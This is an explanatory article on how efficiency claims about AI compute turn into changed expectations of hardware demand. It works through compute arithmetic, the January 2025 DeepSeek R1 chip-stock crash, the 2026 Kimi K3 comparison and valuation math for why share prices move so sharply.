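# Why expert and investor views on the hardware needed for AI change quickly, and how reliable such reassessments are

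## What does it mean to say how much hardware AI needs?

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) or close relatives, which companies install in data centres by the hundred thousand. Researchers use the word *compute* for the calculation needed to train or run an AI model, and by extension for the chips that do it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a data release from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Chipmakers, their shareholders, power companies and governments have investments or plans that depend on how much compute AI will need in a few years.

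Views on how much hardware AI needs can change within days. The change usually starts with an *efficiency claim*, a public statement that some result now takes less compute, memory or money than before. A *reassessment* may follow, which is a change in the hardware that investors or experts expect AI to need. The best-known case is the fall in chip shares in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model. Getting from the claim to the reassessment takes several steps, and the first difficulty is deciding what "need" means.

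### Two quantities under one name

"AI will need less hardware" can mean that a fixed capability, such as a given score on a test for language models, now takes less compute to reach. It can also mean that the industry as a whole will buy fewer chips. Headlines often confuse the two meanings. For years, the compute needed for a fixed capability has been falling fast while the industry's total compute has been rising fast.

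The amount of hardware needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls as efficiency improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this with a threefold improvement each year, at which a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues covering 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly improvement of between slightly under twofold and slightly over sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a wider range, with a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80% interval from 2 to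 50, and its author jokes about how easily that guess could change. The data are thin because few developers publish their training compute and benchmarks stop being useful too quickly to show long trends.

Epoch AI measures a company's fleet of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. By that measure, OpenAI's fleet grew roughly 17-fold, from about 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

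A company can use less compute for a final training run, the one that produces the released model, in the same year that it spends more on compute overall. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for the older GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was better on a range of benchmarks. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Anyone who looked only at the final run would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI needed fewer chips.

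Researchers often multiply growth in hardware by gains in algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better chips per dollar, 2.5-fold from growing investment and threefold from better algorithms, then rounds the product down to a tenfold yearly gain in "effective compute". Counted this way, an efficiency gain increases what the hardware can achieve rather than reducing spending on hardware.

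Prices add to the confusion because a price cut looks like an efficiency gain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about five- to tenfold a year. But prices also fall because chips get cheaper and sellers compete, so a model that sells for a tenth of last year's price probably still needs more than a tenth of the compute. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the algorithmic part of the price decline on one science benchmark is 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

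### How to count it

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Chipmakers advertise a peak speed in FLOP per second. The H800, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14, or about a quadrillion. Real jobs fall well short of the peak because the chip sits idle while data arrive from memory or from other chips. The share of the peak that a job achieves is its *utilisation*, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, however much computation it does.

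A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, and it reads and writes text in *tokens*, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Running the model on one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP per parameter. Training does that and then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs another 4. The sum gives a famous rule of thumb, which How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives in full:

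training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The rule counts only "active" parameters because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Parameters that a token doesn't use require no calculation, although they still take up memory. The rule also leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the others in the text. For a large model, this omission matters little until texts reach about 64,000 tokens, when attention takes as much calculation as everything else.

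A small example from *UberWeb* (2026) has 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. An H800 at 30% utilisation delivers about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the run takes about 17,000 GPU-hours, or 17 hours on 1,000 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $34,000. Halving utilisation to 15% would double the bill without changing the FLOP count.

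Outsiders have to guess at some of these inputs for most leading models. Epoch AI's 90% interval extends threefold either way for estimates it labels "confident" and about 31-fold for those it labels "speculative", which include its estimate for GPT-4. A claimed twofold saving over a rival's undisclosed training run is smaller than either margin of error.

The final run is also only one of the jobs that chips do. Developers use them beforehand for experiments, trial models that nobody releases, and generating artificial training data, and afterwards for *inference*, which means running the finished model to answer requests. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs' share of R&D compute spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The last two are much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market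 filings disclosed the totals. Three companies is a small sample and the error bars are wide, but in all three most of the money went to other work. The figures are in dollars, and experiments tend to use chips less fully, so the final run's share of the FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

### From an efficiency gain to a purchase

For inference, the number of chips follows from a short formula:

inference chips needed = (tasks × tokens per task × FLOP per token) ÷ (FLOP one chip delivers in the period at actual utilisation)

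The total also includes the chips for training and experiments. An efficiency claim normally concerns one term of this formula, but the amount of hardware bought depends on all of them.

Suppose a service handles a billion tasks a day at 1,000 tokens each, using a model with 100 billion active parameters, which requires 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Suppose also that each chip delivers 10^19 FLOP a day, or about 12% of its peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. Then a developer finds a way to get the same quality from a tenth of the active parameters.

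| Situation | Tasks per day | Tokens per task | FLOP per token | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 billion | 1,000 | 2 × 10^11 | 20,000 |
| Efficient model, same use | 1 billion | 1,000 | 2 × 10^10 | 2,000 |
| Efficient model, longer answers | 1 billion | 10,000 | 2 × 10^10 | 20,000 |
| Efficient model, longer answers, more tasks | 10 billion | 10,000 | 2 × 10^10 | 200,000 |

The numbers are invented, but the trend in the third column is real. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and Epoch AI has found that responses to benchmark questions are getting longer over time. *The Price of Progress* likewise notes that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. Lower prices may or may not cause the extra use (the rebound effect), but the arithmetic is the same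 either way.

Memory use also affects how many chips are needed, because it can lower utilisation, which is in the bottom half of the formula. While a model writes, it stores its processing of the earlier text in memory, in the *KV cache*, to avoid repeating that work for every new token. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a moderately sized model needs 8 gigabytes of cache for one text of about 8,000 tokens. As memory fills up and the chip spends its time moving data, utilisation falls. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for inference than for training. A method that compresses the cache may therefore save chips without changing the FLOP per token, by letting each chip serve more users at once. How many chips it saves depends on whether memory was the bottleneck, which varies from one service to the next.

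The formula doesn't cover all of a company's chips, so a tenfold saving in one use of compute can reduce the total by much less than 90%. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to R&D, so a tenfold saving on inference alone would cut its total by 45% if everything else stayed the same. For Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate 2025 spending of $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. The same saving there would cut the total by about 36%. Making the final training run ten times cheaper would have a smaller effect. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, it would reduce the R&D compute bill by around 9%, unless the same technique also made experiments cheaper, as it well might.

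### Where expectations show up

Nobody can observe an expectation directly. What people can observe are share prices, analysts' spending models and researchers' forecasts, and these measure different things.

A share price is what investors will pay for a claim on one company's future profits. It depends partly on how many chips the world needs, but also on the company's profit margin, its competitors and interest rates. Nvidia's shares could fall because its customers were switching to Google's chips, even if total demand for compute were unchanged. Share prices can also move on news about people, and such moves are poor evidence of how much compute investors expect AI to need. Eastmoney's *重磅报告突袭！GPU资本开支预测遭下调* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial portal, reported that Nvidia's shares rose 30% on the day its co-founder Jensen Huang returned to the company and then lost nearly 10% over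 the next two trading days.

Analysts' models come closer to measuring hardware, but most of their headline figures are in dollars. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, sells a model of AI chip shipments and prices to chip companies, investors and suppliers. On 13 November 2026 it cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 by 40%, to $923 billion, as EconoTimes reported in *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The model calculates spending as shipments multiplied by average price, and much of the cut came from lower forecast prices. Forecast hardware fell much less. According to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* by 456X Semi-AI (2026), the same update cut the forecast area of processor silicon for 2030 by only 15% and the amount of high-speed memory by 12%. SemiAnalysis attributed the changes mainly to slower revenue growth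 at the AI labs, tighter financing and delayed data centres, rather than to a new efficiency method.

Researchers' forecasts mostly concern physical quantities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and that if this continued until 2030, the largest models could be trained with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today. This extrapolation covers only the largest training runs and leaves out inference, so working out how many chips to buy would require further assumptions.

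The same news can move these measures in opposite directions. If Nvidia halved its prices and customers bought 50% more chips, spending would fall by a quarter and Nvidia's share price would very likely drop, but the world would gain more new compute than before.

### Three tests

An efficiency claim has to pass three tests before it gives anyone a reason to expect fewer chips. The obvious one is that its figures must be right and must compare like with like. Even accurate figures can support a false claim if they measure different things. For example, comparing the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 with the $5 billion it spent on all R&D compute would suggest a tenfold saving, even though both figures are for the same company.

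Even a correct claim about an efficiency gain may not hold at larger scale or in everyday use. The size of a gain often changes with the amount of computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These experiments were tiny beside a commercial training run, so it takes a long extrapolation to conclude that the advantage keeps growing. Other gains could shrink with scale. A gain may also not carry over to practice, where texts can be long, many people may use the model at once, and chips may be held up by something other than the step that got faster.

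The last test is whether the gain changes what companies buy, which also depends on the other terms of the formula. A claim can be true and hold up in full-scale service but still fail this test. In the bottom row of the table, for example, the new model takes a tenth of the compute per token, yet its owner needs ten times as many chips.

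## What happened to expectations when DeepSeek released R1?

Chip shares crashed in January 2025, a month after DeepSeek made the efficiency claim behind the crash. DeepSeek, which is owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, published a technical report on its general-purpose language model V3 on 27 December 2024. It put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares that figure with estimates from Stanford University's AI Index of the compute cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 (about $79 million) and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (about $170 million).

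DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for two months, or about 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta had used around 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100 for Llama 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

### A week's delay

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. It scored about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone with enough chips could run the model and check its scores, but outsiders could not use the weights to check what training had cost.

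Specialists noticed R1 at once, but public attention took about a week to peak. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of posts on a social network, dates the peak to 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's US App Store. The researchers took that date from app rankings, press coverage and the market fall rather than from the posts. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found a similar pattern in US Google searches for "DeepSeek", which jumped on the day of the release, climbed steadily and peaked on 28 January, the day after the crash. Some of the attention was therefore probably a result of the falling shares rather than a cause.

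When the cost figure reached the general press, reporters attached it to the wrong model. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, described R1 as the product of an alleged $6 million budget, but that figure was for V3. A later account in *Nature* put the cost of R1's own reinforcement learning, one of the last stages of its training, at about $294,000. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, wrote that R1 was small enough to run on a laptop, but this was true only of much smaller versions, since the full model has 671 billion parameters.

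Estimates of the saving varied too. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported that DeepSeek had spent 3% to 5% of what o1 reportedly cost OpenAI to develop. Analysts at the bank Mizuho cited data in which DeepSeek's training and inference costs were a hundredth of those of a recent OpenAI model and a tenth of those of Llama 3. An investor reading the coverage that week could have concluded that the saving was anywhere from tenfold to a hundredfold.

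### The losses of 27 January

Taboga dates the market reaction to 24–27 January. He measures from the close on Friday the 24th, so all the falls he reports for the period happened on Monday the 27th.

Nvidia's shares fell 17% that Monday, from about $142 to $118.50. The company lost about $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. The PHLX Semiconductor Index (SOX), which tracks chip companies, fell 9.2% by KrASIA's figures and 9.1% by Taboga's, its steepest one-day fall since March 2020. McKenna reported that by mid-afternoon Broadcom had lost over 19% and the US-listed shares of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, had lost more than 15%.

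Power companies' shares fell as hard as chipmakers', and some fell harder. Vistra and Constellation Energy had been among the ten best performers in the S&P 500 in 2024 because investors expected data centres to need a lot of electricity. On Monday afternoon Vistra was down by more than a quarter and Constellation by 20%. In Europe, Siemens Energy, which makes gas turbines and high-voltage equipment, also fell 20%, while the electrical suppliers Schneider Electric and Legrand lost 9% and 7%. Matthew Donen, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption*, said that if AI models cost less to run than people had thought, investors would expect less electricity use and so fewer orders for turbines.

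Shares in companies that build and host data centres also fell sharply. Oracle fell roughly 15%. It was one of the main investors in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that President Trump had announced the week before. Texas Pacific Land, a landowner whose shares had more than doubled in 2024 on hopes of a data-centre boom in West Texas, fell over 11%.

The biggest buyers of AI chips did much better. Microsoft lost 2.1%, Amazon gained 0.2% and Meta gained 1.9%. This pattern suggests investors thought that AI would need less hardware, which would hurt hardware sellers and save buyers money. If AI as a whole had seemed less valuable, the buyers' shares should have fallen sharply too.

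Lenders were also much calmer than shareholders. Robert Schiffman, a credit analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, noted that the extra interest investors demanded on the affected companies' bonds had risen by at most 0.1 percentage points (Taipei Times, 2025). Bondholders get paid as long as the company stays solvent, so this suggests that investors expected less growth but not bankruptcies. Barclays strategists thought bonds backed by data centres carried little risk compared with shares. Their main worry was a lasting change in how investors saw data centres, like the one that had hurt office buildings.

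### What people concluded that week

Most forecasts of lower demand for hardware were conditional. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, said that if DeepSeek really had built a better product, the world could need fewer chips, less new power generation and fewer large data centres. The asset manager T. Rowe Price wrote that a significant recalibration of AI spending could call into question the high valuations of some American technology shares. Kenneth Lamont of Morningstar was less guarded. He thought DeepSeek had already shown that developers could rely less on brute-force computing, which overturned the assumption that hardware giants like Nvidia would keep benefiting from scale.

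On Wall Street, the more common view was that investors had overreacted. The investment bank Jefferies told clients on the day of the fall that R1 was "evolution, not revolution" and that the market's reaction was "largely overdone". Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities called the fall a chance to buy. He argued that launching a competitive chatbot was much easier than building broad AI infrastructure, and that no major US company would build on DeepSeek.

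Others doubted the cost claim itself. Tristan Gerra of Baird said that DeepSeek had built on existing research, so its costs were "not remotely comparable" with those of a model built from scratch. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, had told CNBC the week before that he understood DeepSeek to have 50,000 H100s, which US export controls barred it from buying, but he offered no public proof. DeepSeek acknowledged having 10,000 older A100 chips, bought before the controls, as well as the H800s.

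A third group accepted the saving and expected it to increase demand. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient use of a resource tended to raise total consumption of it. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, made the same argument about computing and added, "The markets are getting it wrong." Mizuho's analysts and Ed Mills of Raymond James told clients much the same. Oppenheimer's analysts expected the big cloud companies to adopt DeepSeek's techniques if they proved sound, whatever the true cost had been.

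The people who called the fall overdone disagreed about why. Gerra and Wang thought the saving was smaller than advertised, while Nadella and Gelsinger thought a real saving would sell more chips. If Gerra was right, the smaller saving would also create less of the extra demand Nadella expected. Some of these people also had money at stake. Microsoft was spending billions on data centres, and Nvidia praised R1 as "an excellent AI advancement" while pointing out that running such models takes significant numbers of its GPUs. Their arguments could still be right, and reasoning models do use more compute when they answer.

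OpenAI responded more with accusations and products than with a view on hardware. On 29 January it suggested that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately distilled" OpenAI's models, meaning trained on their outputs. Two days later it released o3-mini, a new reasoning model. Mercer, Spillard and Martin's *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) noted that OpenAI had also cut its prices twice within days.

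People who followed US export controls on chips also disagreed about whether R1 showed that the controls had failed. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in the *Financial Times* that the US had inadvertently pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient by limiting their access to chips. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, replied in effect that efficiency didn't make chips less useful. A lab that had learned to do more with each chip would still want more of them, to run more experiments and to let its models try a problem many times. American labs would have the same reason to keep buying chips, so his argument also bears on total demand. Kahn added that if Wang was right about the 50,000 H100s, the problem was how the US enforced its controls rather than the policy itself.

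### The comparison with Kimi K3

Eighteen months later, investors reacted to another Chinese release, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The model, released on 16 July 2026, had 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights. Like R1, K3 scored close to the best closed models, but it wasn't especially cheap. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used a lot of tokens, which reduced the saving. Running one standard suite of tests cost $2,437 with K3, only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.8 times as much as with xAI's Grok 4.5.

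Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared how share prices moved around the releases of R1 and K3. He measured returns from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last, so the R1 returns cover one trading day and the K3 returns cover two.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
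| SOX chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount in January 2025 and July 2026. But the worst falls in January 2025 were at Nvidia and other hardware suppliers, while those in July 2026 were at Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax, two Chinese labs that compete with Moonshot.

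According to Taboga, investors learned different things from the two releases. R1 raised the possibility that a company could train and run a leading model for a small fraction of the cost analysts had assumed, in which case forecasts of chip sales were too high. K3 increased competition, because one more company could now sell a near-leading model at roughly the going price. That was bad for companies selling something similar, most obviously Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and none of them lost more than 1.3%. Within days of K3's release, Moonshot ran short of capacity and temporarily stopped taking new subscribers, so K3 did not look like a sign that the world had too many chips.

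His reading is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was publicly traded in January 2025, so nobody can say how their shares would have reacted to R1. They might have fallen then too, since R1 was also a strong new open-weight competitor. The difference in Nvidia's losses is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

Taboga warns against treating any of the returns as the effect of a release. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and the K3 window also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and a re-escalation of the war between the US and Iran. He doesn't adjust the returns for any of this. He points out that K3 could have lowered Nvidia's share price by more than 4.6%, because other news might have been pushing the price up. The choice of dates is also partly arbitrary. He took them from market commentary, so he picked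 days when commentators were already linking the falls to the models.

The chip index fell 5.8% in the K3 window, even though K3's release included no claim that it needed much less hardware. One headline that Taboga cites attributed a $3.3 trillion loss in chip stocks to K3. Some of that loss surely came from the sell-off in chip shares that overlapped with the release, but raw returns don't show how much.

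### Studies that adjust for the wider market

Researchers use event studies to try to deal with part of this problem. They estimate how each share would normally have moved, given what the whole market did, and subtract that from how it actually moved. They then add up these differences, called *abnormal returns*, over the event window, the days over which they measure the reaction.

The most detailed event study of R1 is a doctoral dissertation, Zhao's *Open-source generative AI and firm value* (2026). It covers US companies that use or plan to use generative AI, as well as those that supply it. Zhao found that companies with high exposure to the technology gained 1.2% relative to the others, while AI providers and their hardware suppliers had negative abnormal returns. In the 2025 draft, Zhao measured exposure by how often managers had mentioned generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and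 2024. The median company hadn't mentioned it at all, so a company with few mentions could count as highly exposed. From 21 to 28 January, providers and suppliers lost 4.6% on average, after adjustment for the market, company size and share price relative to book value.

In the draft, Zhao estimates that the 733 high-exposure companies gained about $200 billion between them. That's roughly a third of what Nvidia alone lost in a day, but it supports the idea that investors expected R1 to save some companies money. The gains also didn't reverse over the following month, as they might have if they had come from brief excitement.

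The 4.6% is harder to interpret. The group includes Apple, Tesla and every company in two broad industries, computers and electronic equipment, and many of these companies have little to do with AI chips. The window also includes the Stargate announcement, which probably lifted some of the same shares. A smaller event study, *Silicon Disruption* (2025), also found a significant negative reaction in US semiconductor shares. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the fall was just an ordinary bad day for the market, but they only measure what investors came to believe, which may be wrong.

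### Nvidia's share price afterwards

If the fall was overdone, one might expect Nvidia's shares to have recovered. They did, but not at first.

| Date | Nvidia share price | Change since the close on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Late March 2025 | about $109 | −8% |
| 8 July 2025 | $160.00 | +35% |
| 17 November 2025 | $186.60 | +57% |
| End of 2025 | about $186.50 | +57% |
| 6 October 2026 (record close) | $239.24 | +102% |
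| 19 November 2026 | $145.98 | +23% |
| 1 December 2026 | $154.57 | +30% |

The March figure comes from the price target of Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein. Invezz (2025) reported that the target was $185, nearly 70% above the share price at the time. Rasgon thought fears of an AI slowdown were overblown, because lower costs had driven semiconductor demand for five or six decades. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was by then arguing that a reasoning model like R1 needs 100 times more compute than a model that doesn't reason.

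Less than six months after the fall, the shares were well above their old level, and by November 2025 they had passed Rasgon's target. Most of the prices in the table come from Morningstar's *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (2026), a set of market statistics published during the next big decline, which began after the record close of 6 October 2026. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *英伟达股价跌幅扩大至4.5%，报139.430美元/股* (2026) that the shares traded as low as $139.43 on 20 November. At that price, someone who had bought Nvidia just before the DeepSeek crash and held for 22 months would have had a small loss.

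Nvidia's sales were booming throughout, with quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice the figure a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low*, 2026). Parry and Backus (2026), in *Dow drops below Pam Bondi threshold of 50,000 as Nvidia shares slide*, linked the sell-off of 19 November to worries about the AI industry, regulation and higher interest rates. Huang also resigned as chief executive that month and then returned. ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026) listed his resignation and Anthropic's stock-market debut among the news investors were weighing. The SemiAnalysis forecast cut of 13 November came amid these events. By 28 November the shares had lost 26% for the month (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation*, 2026). They had recovered a little by 1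 December, the date of the last price in the table (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average*, 2026).

Which of the January 2025 arguments these prices support depends on the date chosen, even though V3 and R1 themselves did not change. The pessimists looked right in late March 2025 and badly wrong in October 2026. Six weeks later, the shares were back where they had been before DeepSeek was known outside the field.

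Even a steady rise in the share price would not have shown whose reasoning was right. The shares reached Rasgon's target of $185, but that could have been because lower costs drove demand, as he argued, or because the saving was never as large as investors had feared, which was closer to Gerra's view. Later advances unrelated to DeepSeek could also have raised the price. Jacobsen's warning applied only if DeepSeek had built the better mousetrap, so a high share price can't refute it if DeepSeek hadn't. Settling the matter would require comparing the chips that companies bought after January 2025 with those they would have bought if DeepSeek had never released R1, and nobody can observe the latter.

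## Why can one announcement move share prices so far?

Investors buy a share for the cash the company will earn over decades, and for a growing company most of that cash is many years away. News can therefore lower the share price a lot without affecting this year's sales. Some of the selling in January 2025 may well have been a mistake, but a share price can fall 17% even when investors are reacting reasonably to news.

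### A small cut in expected growth

The simplest valuation formula is for a company whose cash flow grows at the same rate for ever:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand for holding the share. With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 6%, the gap is 4 percentage points, so the company is worth 25 times next year's cash flow. If investors cut their growth forecast to about 5.2%, the gap widens to 4.8 points and the company is worth just under 21 times next year's cash flow. That is a fall of 17%, the same as Nvidia's shares suffered on 27 January 2025.

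Next year's cash flow is the same in both cases. After ten years of slower growth, annual cash flow is 7% lower than in the original forecast, and after twenty years it is 14% lower. The effect on the price is so large because 69% of the company's value in the original forecast came from cash it would earn more than ten years ahead.

The value of a company with faster expected growth is more sensitive to changes in the growth forecast. At 8% growth the gap is only 2 points, and trimming the forecast by 0.4 points lowers the value by 17%. At 2% growth the same fall requires a cut of 1.6 points. No real company grows at one rate forever, and Nvidia in early 2025 was growing far faster than any of these rates, so the formula is useful only for showing how sensitive prices are.

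A share can also lose 17% of its value when investors still expect the company to sell the same number of chips. This happens if they raise the discount rate from 10% to 10.8%, and lower profit margins can have a similar effect. Suppose a chipmaker keeps $55 of every $100 of sales as profit. If competition forces it to cut prices by 10% and its costs stay the same, its profit drops from $55 to $45, or by 18%. If investors expect the lower margins to last, the shares should fall by about as much.

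### The change in belief behind a 17% fall

A growth forecast is an average over different possible futures. Suppose a share is worth $100 if demand for AI chips turns out to be high and $40 if it turns out to be low. If investors give low demand a probability of 10%, they should pay 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $40 = $94. A 17% fall, to $78, makes sense if they now put that probability at about 37%.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows how strong the evidence must be to justify such a change. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 37% is odds of about 5.2 to 9, so the announcement multiplied the odds by about 5.2. This multiplier is the *likelihood ratio*. Here it means that investors should have thought the announcement about five times as likely if demand was going to be low as if it was going to be high.

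The inputs are invented, and the answer moves a good deal when they change:

| Value in the low-demand future, relative to high demand | Probability of low demand before | Probability after a 17% fall | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 37% | 5.2 |
| 40% | 5% | 32% | 9.1 |
| 40% | 20% | 45% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 3.8 |
| 70% | 10% | 65% | 16.7 |

Investors needed less persuading if they already had doubts or thought low demand would be a disaster for the company. If low demand would cost shareholders just 30% of the value, as in the bottom row, only very strong evidence would justify the fall.

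A ratio of 5 may be too high for news like DeepSeek's, because cheap models would also appear in a world where demand for chips is high. Efficiency was already improving about threefold a year, so someone was likely to announce a big saving soon whether demand turned out high or low. The size of the saving is a better reason for surprise. At that rate, the tenfold saving in some accounts of DeepSeek was about two years of ordinary progress arriving at once, and the hundredfold saving in others was about four. But even a real hundredfold saving per task would not determine how many chips the industry buys.

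A ratio of about 2 is easier to defend. It would have raised the probability of low demand from 10% to 18% and lowered the share price by 5%.

Nvidia's shareholders could lose out even if demand for chips doesn't fall, because customers could switch to other suppliers, or the US government could tighten export controls because a Chinese lab has caught up. If the announcement made several bad outcomes more likely at once, the ratio for "Nvidia earns much less than we thought" could be well above the ratio for "AI needs much less hardware". Sensible investors could then have sold the shares down by 17% after changing their minds only a little about how much compute the world needs.

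### How people misjudge the strength of news

Economists have measured the mistakes people make about how much a piece of news should change their minds. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people a single playing card from one of two decks and asked them for the probability that it came from each. The green deck had more spades and the purple deck more diamonds, or the other way round. The researchers changed the mix of suits to vary the strength of the evidence over 16 levels. The weakest card was almost worthless as evidence, and the strongest was about 20 times as likely to have come from one deck as from the other.

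Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but they didn't distinguish enough between weak and strong evidence. Measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, they treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They overreacted to cards with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and underreacted to cards above it. Augenblick and his co-authors think that people usually know whether news should raise or lower their estimate but have only a rough idea of how much it matters, so they guess that its strength is closer to average than it is. In another of their experiments, basketball fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter of a game and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

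It is tempting to conclude that investors took weak news about DeepSeek and blew it up into a 17% fall. The numbers from the card experiment don't support this. The curve that fits the results is

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

By this curve, people treat a true likelihood ratio of 1.2 as about 1.27, and a true ratio of 2 as slightly under 2. They overweight weak evidence by a large proportion, but by far too small an amount to bring the ratio to 5. If the news did deserve a ratio of 5.2, people would on average treat it as 3.6, so the shares should have fallen less than they did.

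Still, interpreting a Chinese technical report is very different from drawing cards from a deck with known proportions. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model of limited attention that predicts overreaction when the situation is complex and the signals are noisy, which describes AI in January 2025 fairly well.

The market data in the paper by Augenblick and his co-authors are more relevant here. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in a real market, so the researchers relied on the fact that a rational person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting more certain. If an investor's probability goes from 50% to 60% and back to 50%, it has moved twice, but the investor is no more certain than at the start. That can happen to anyone once, but if it happens all the time, the investor is overreacting.

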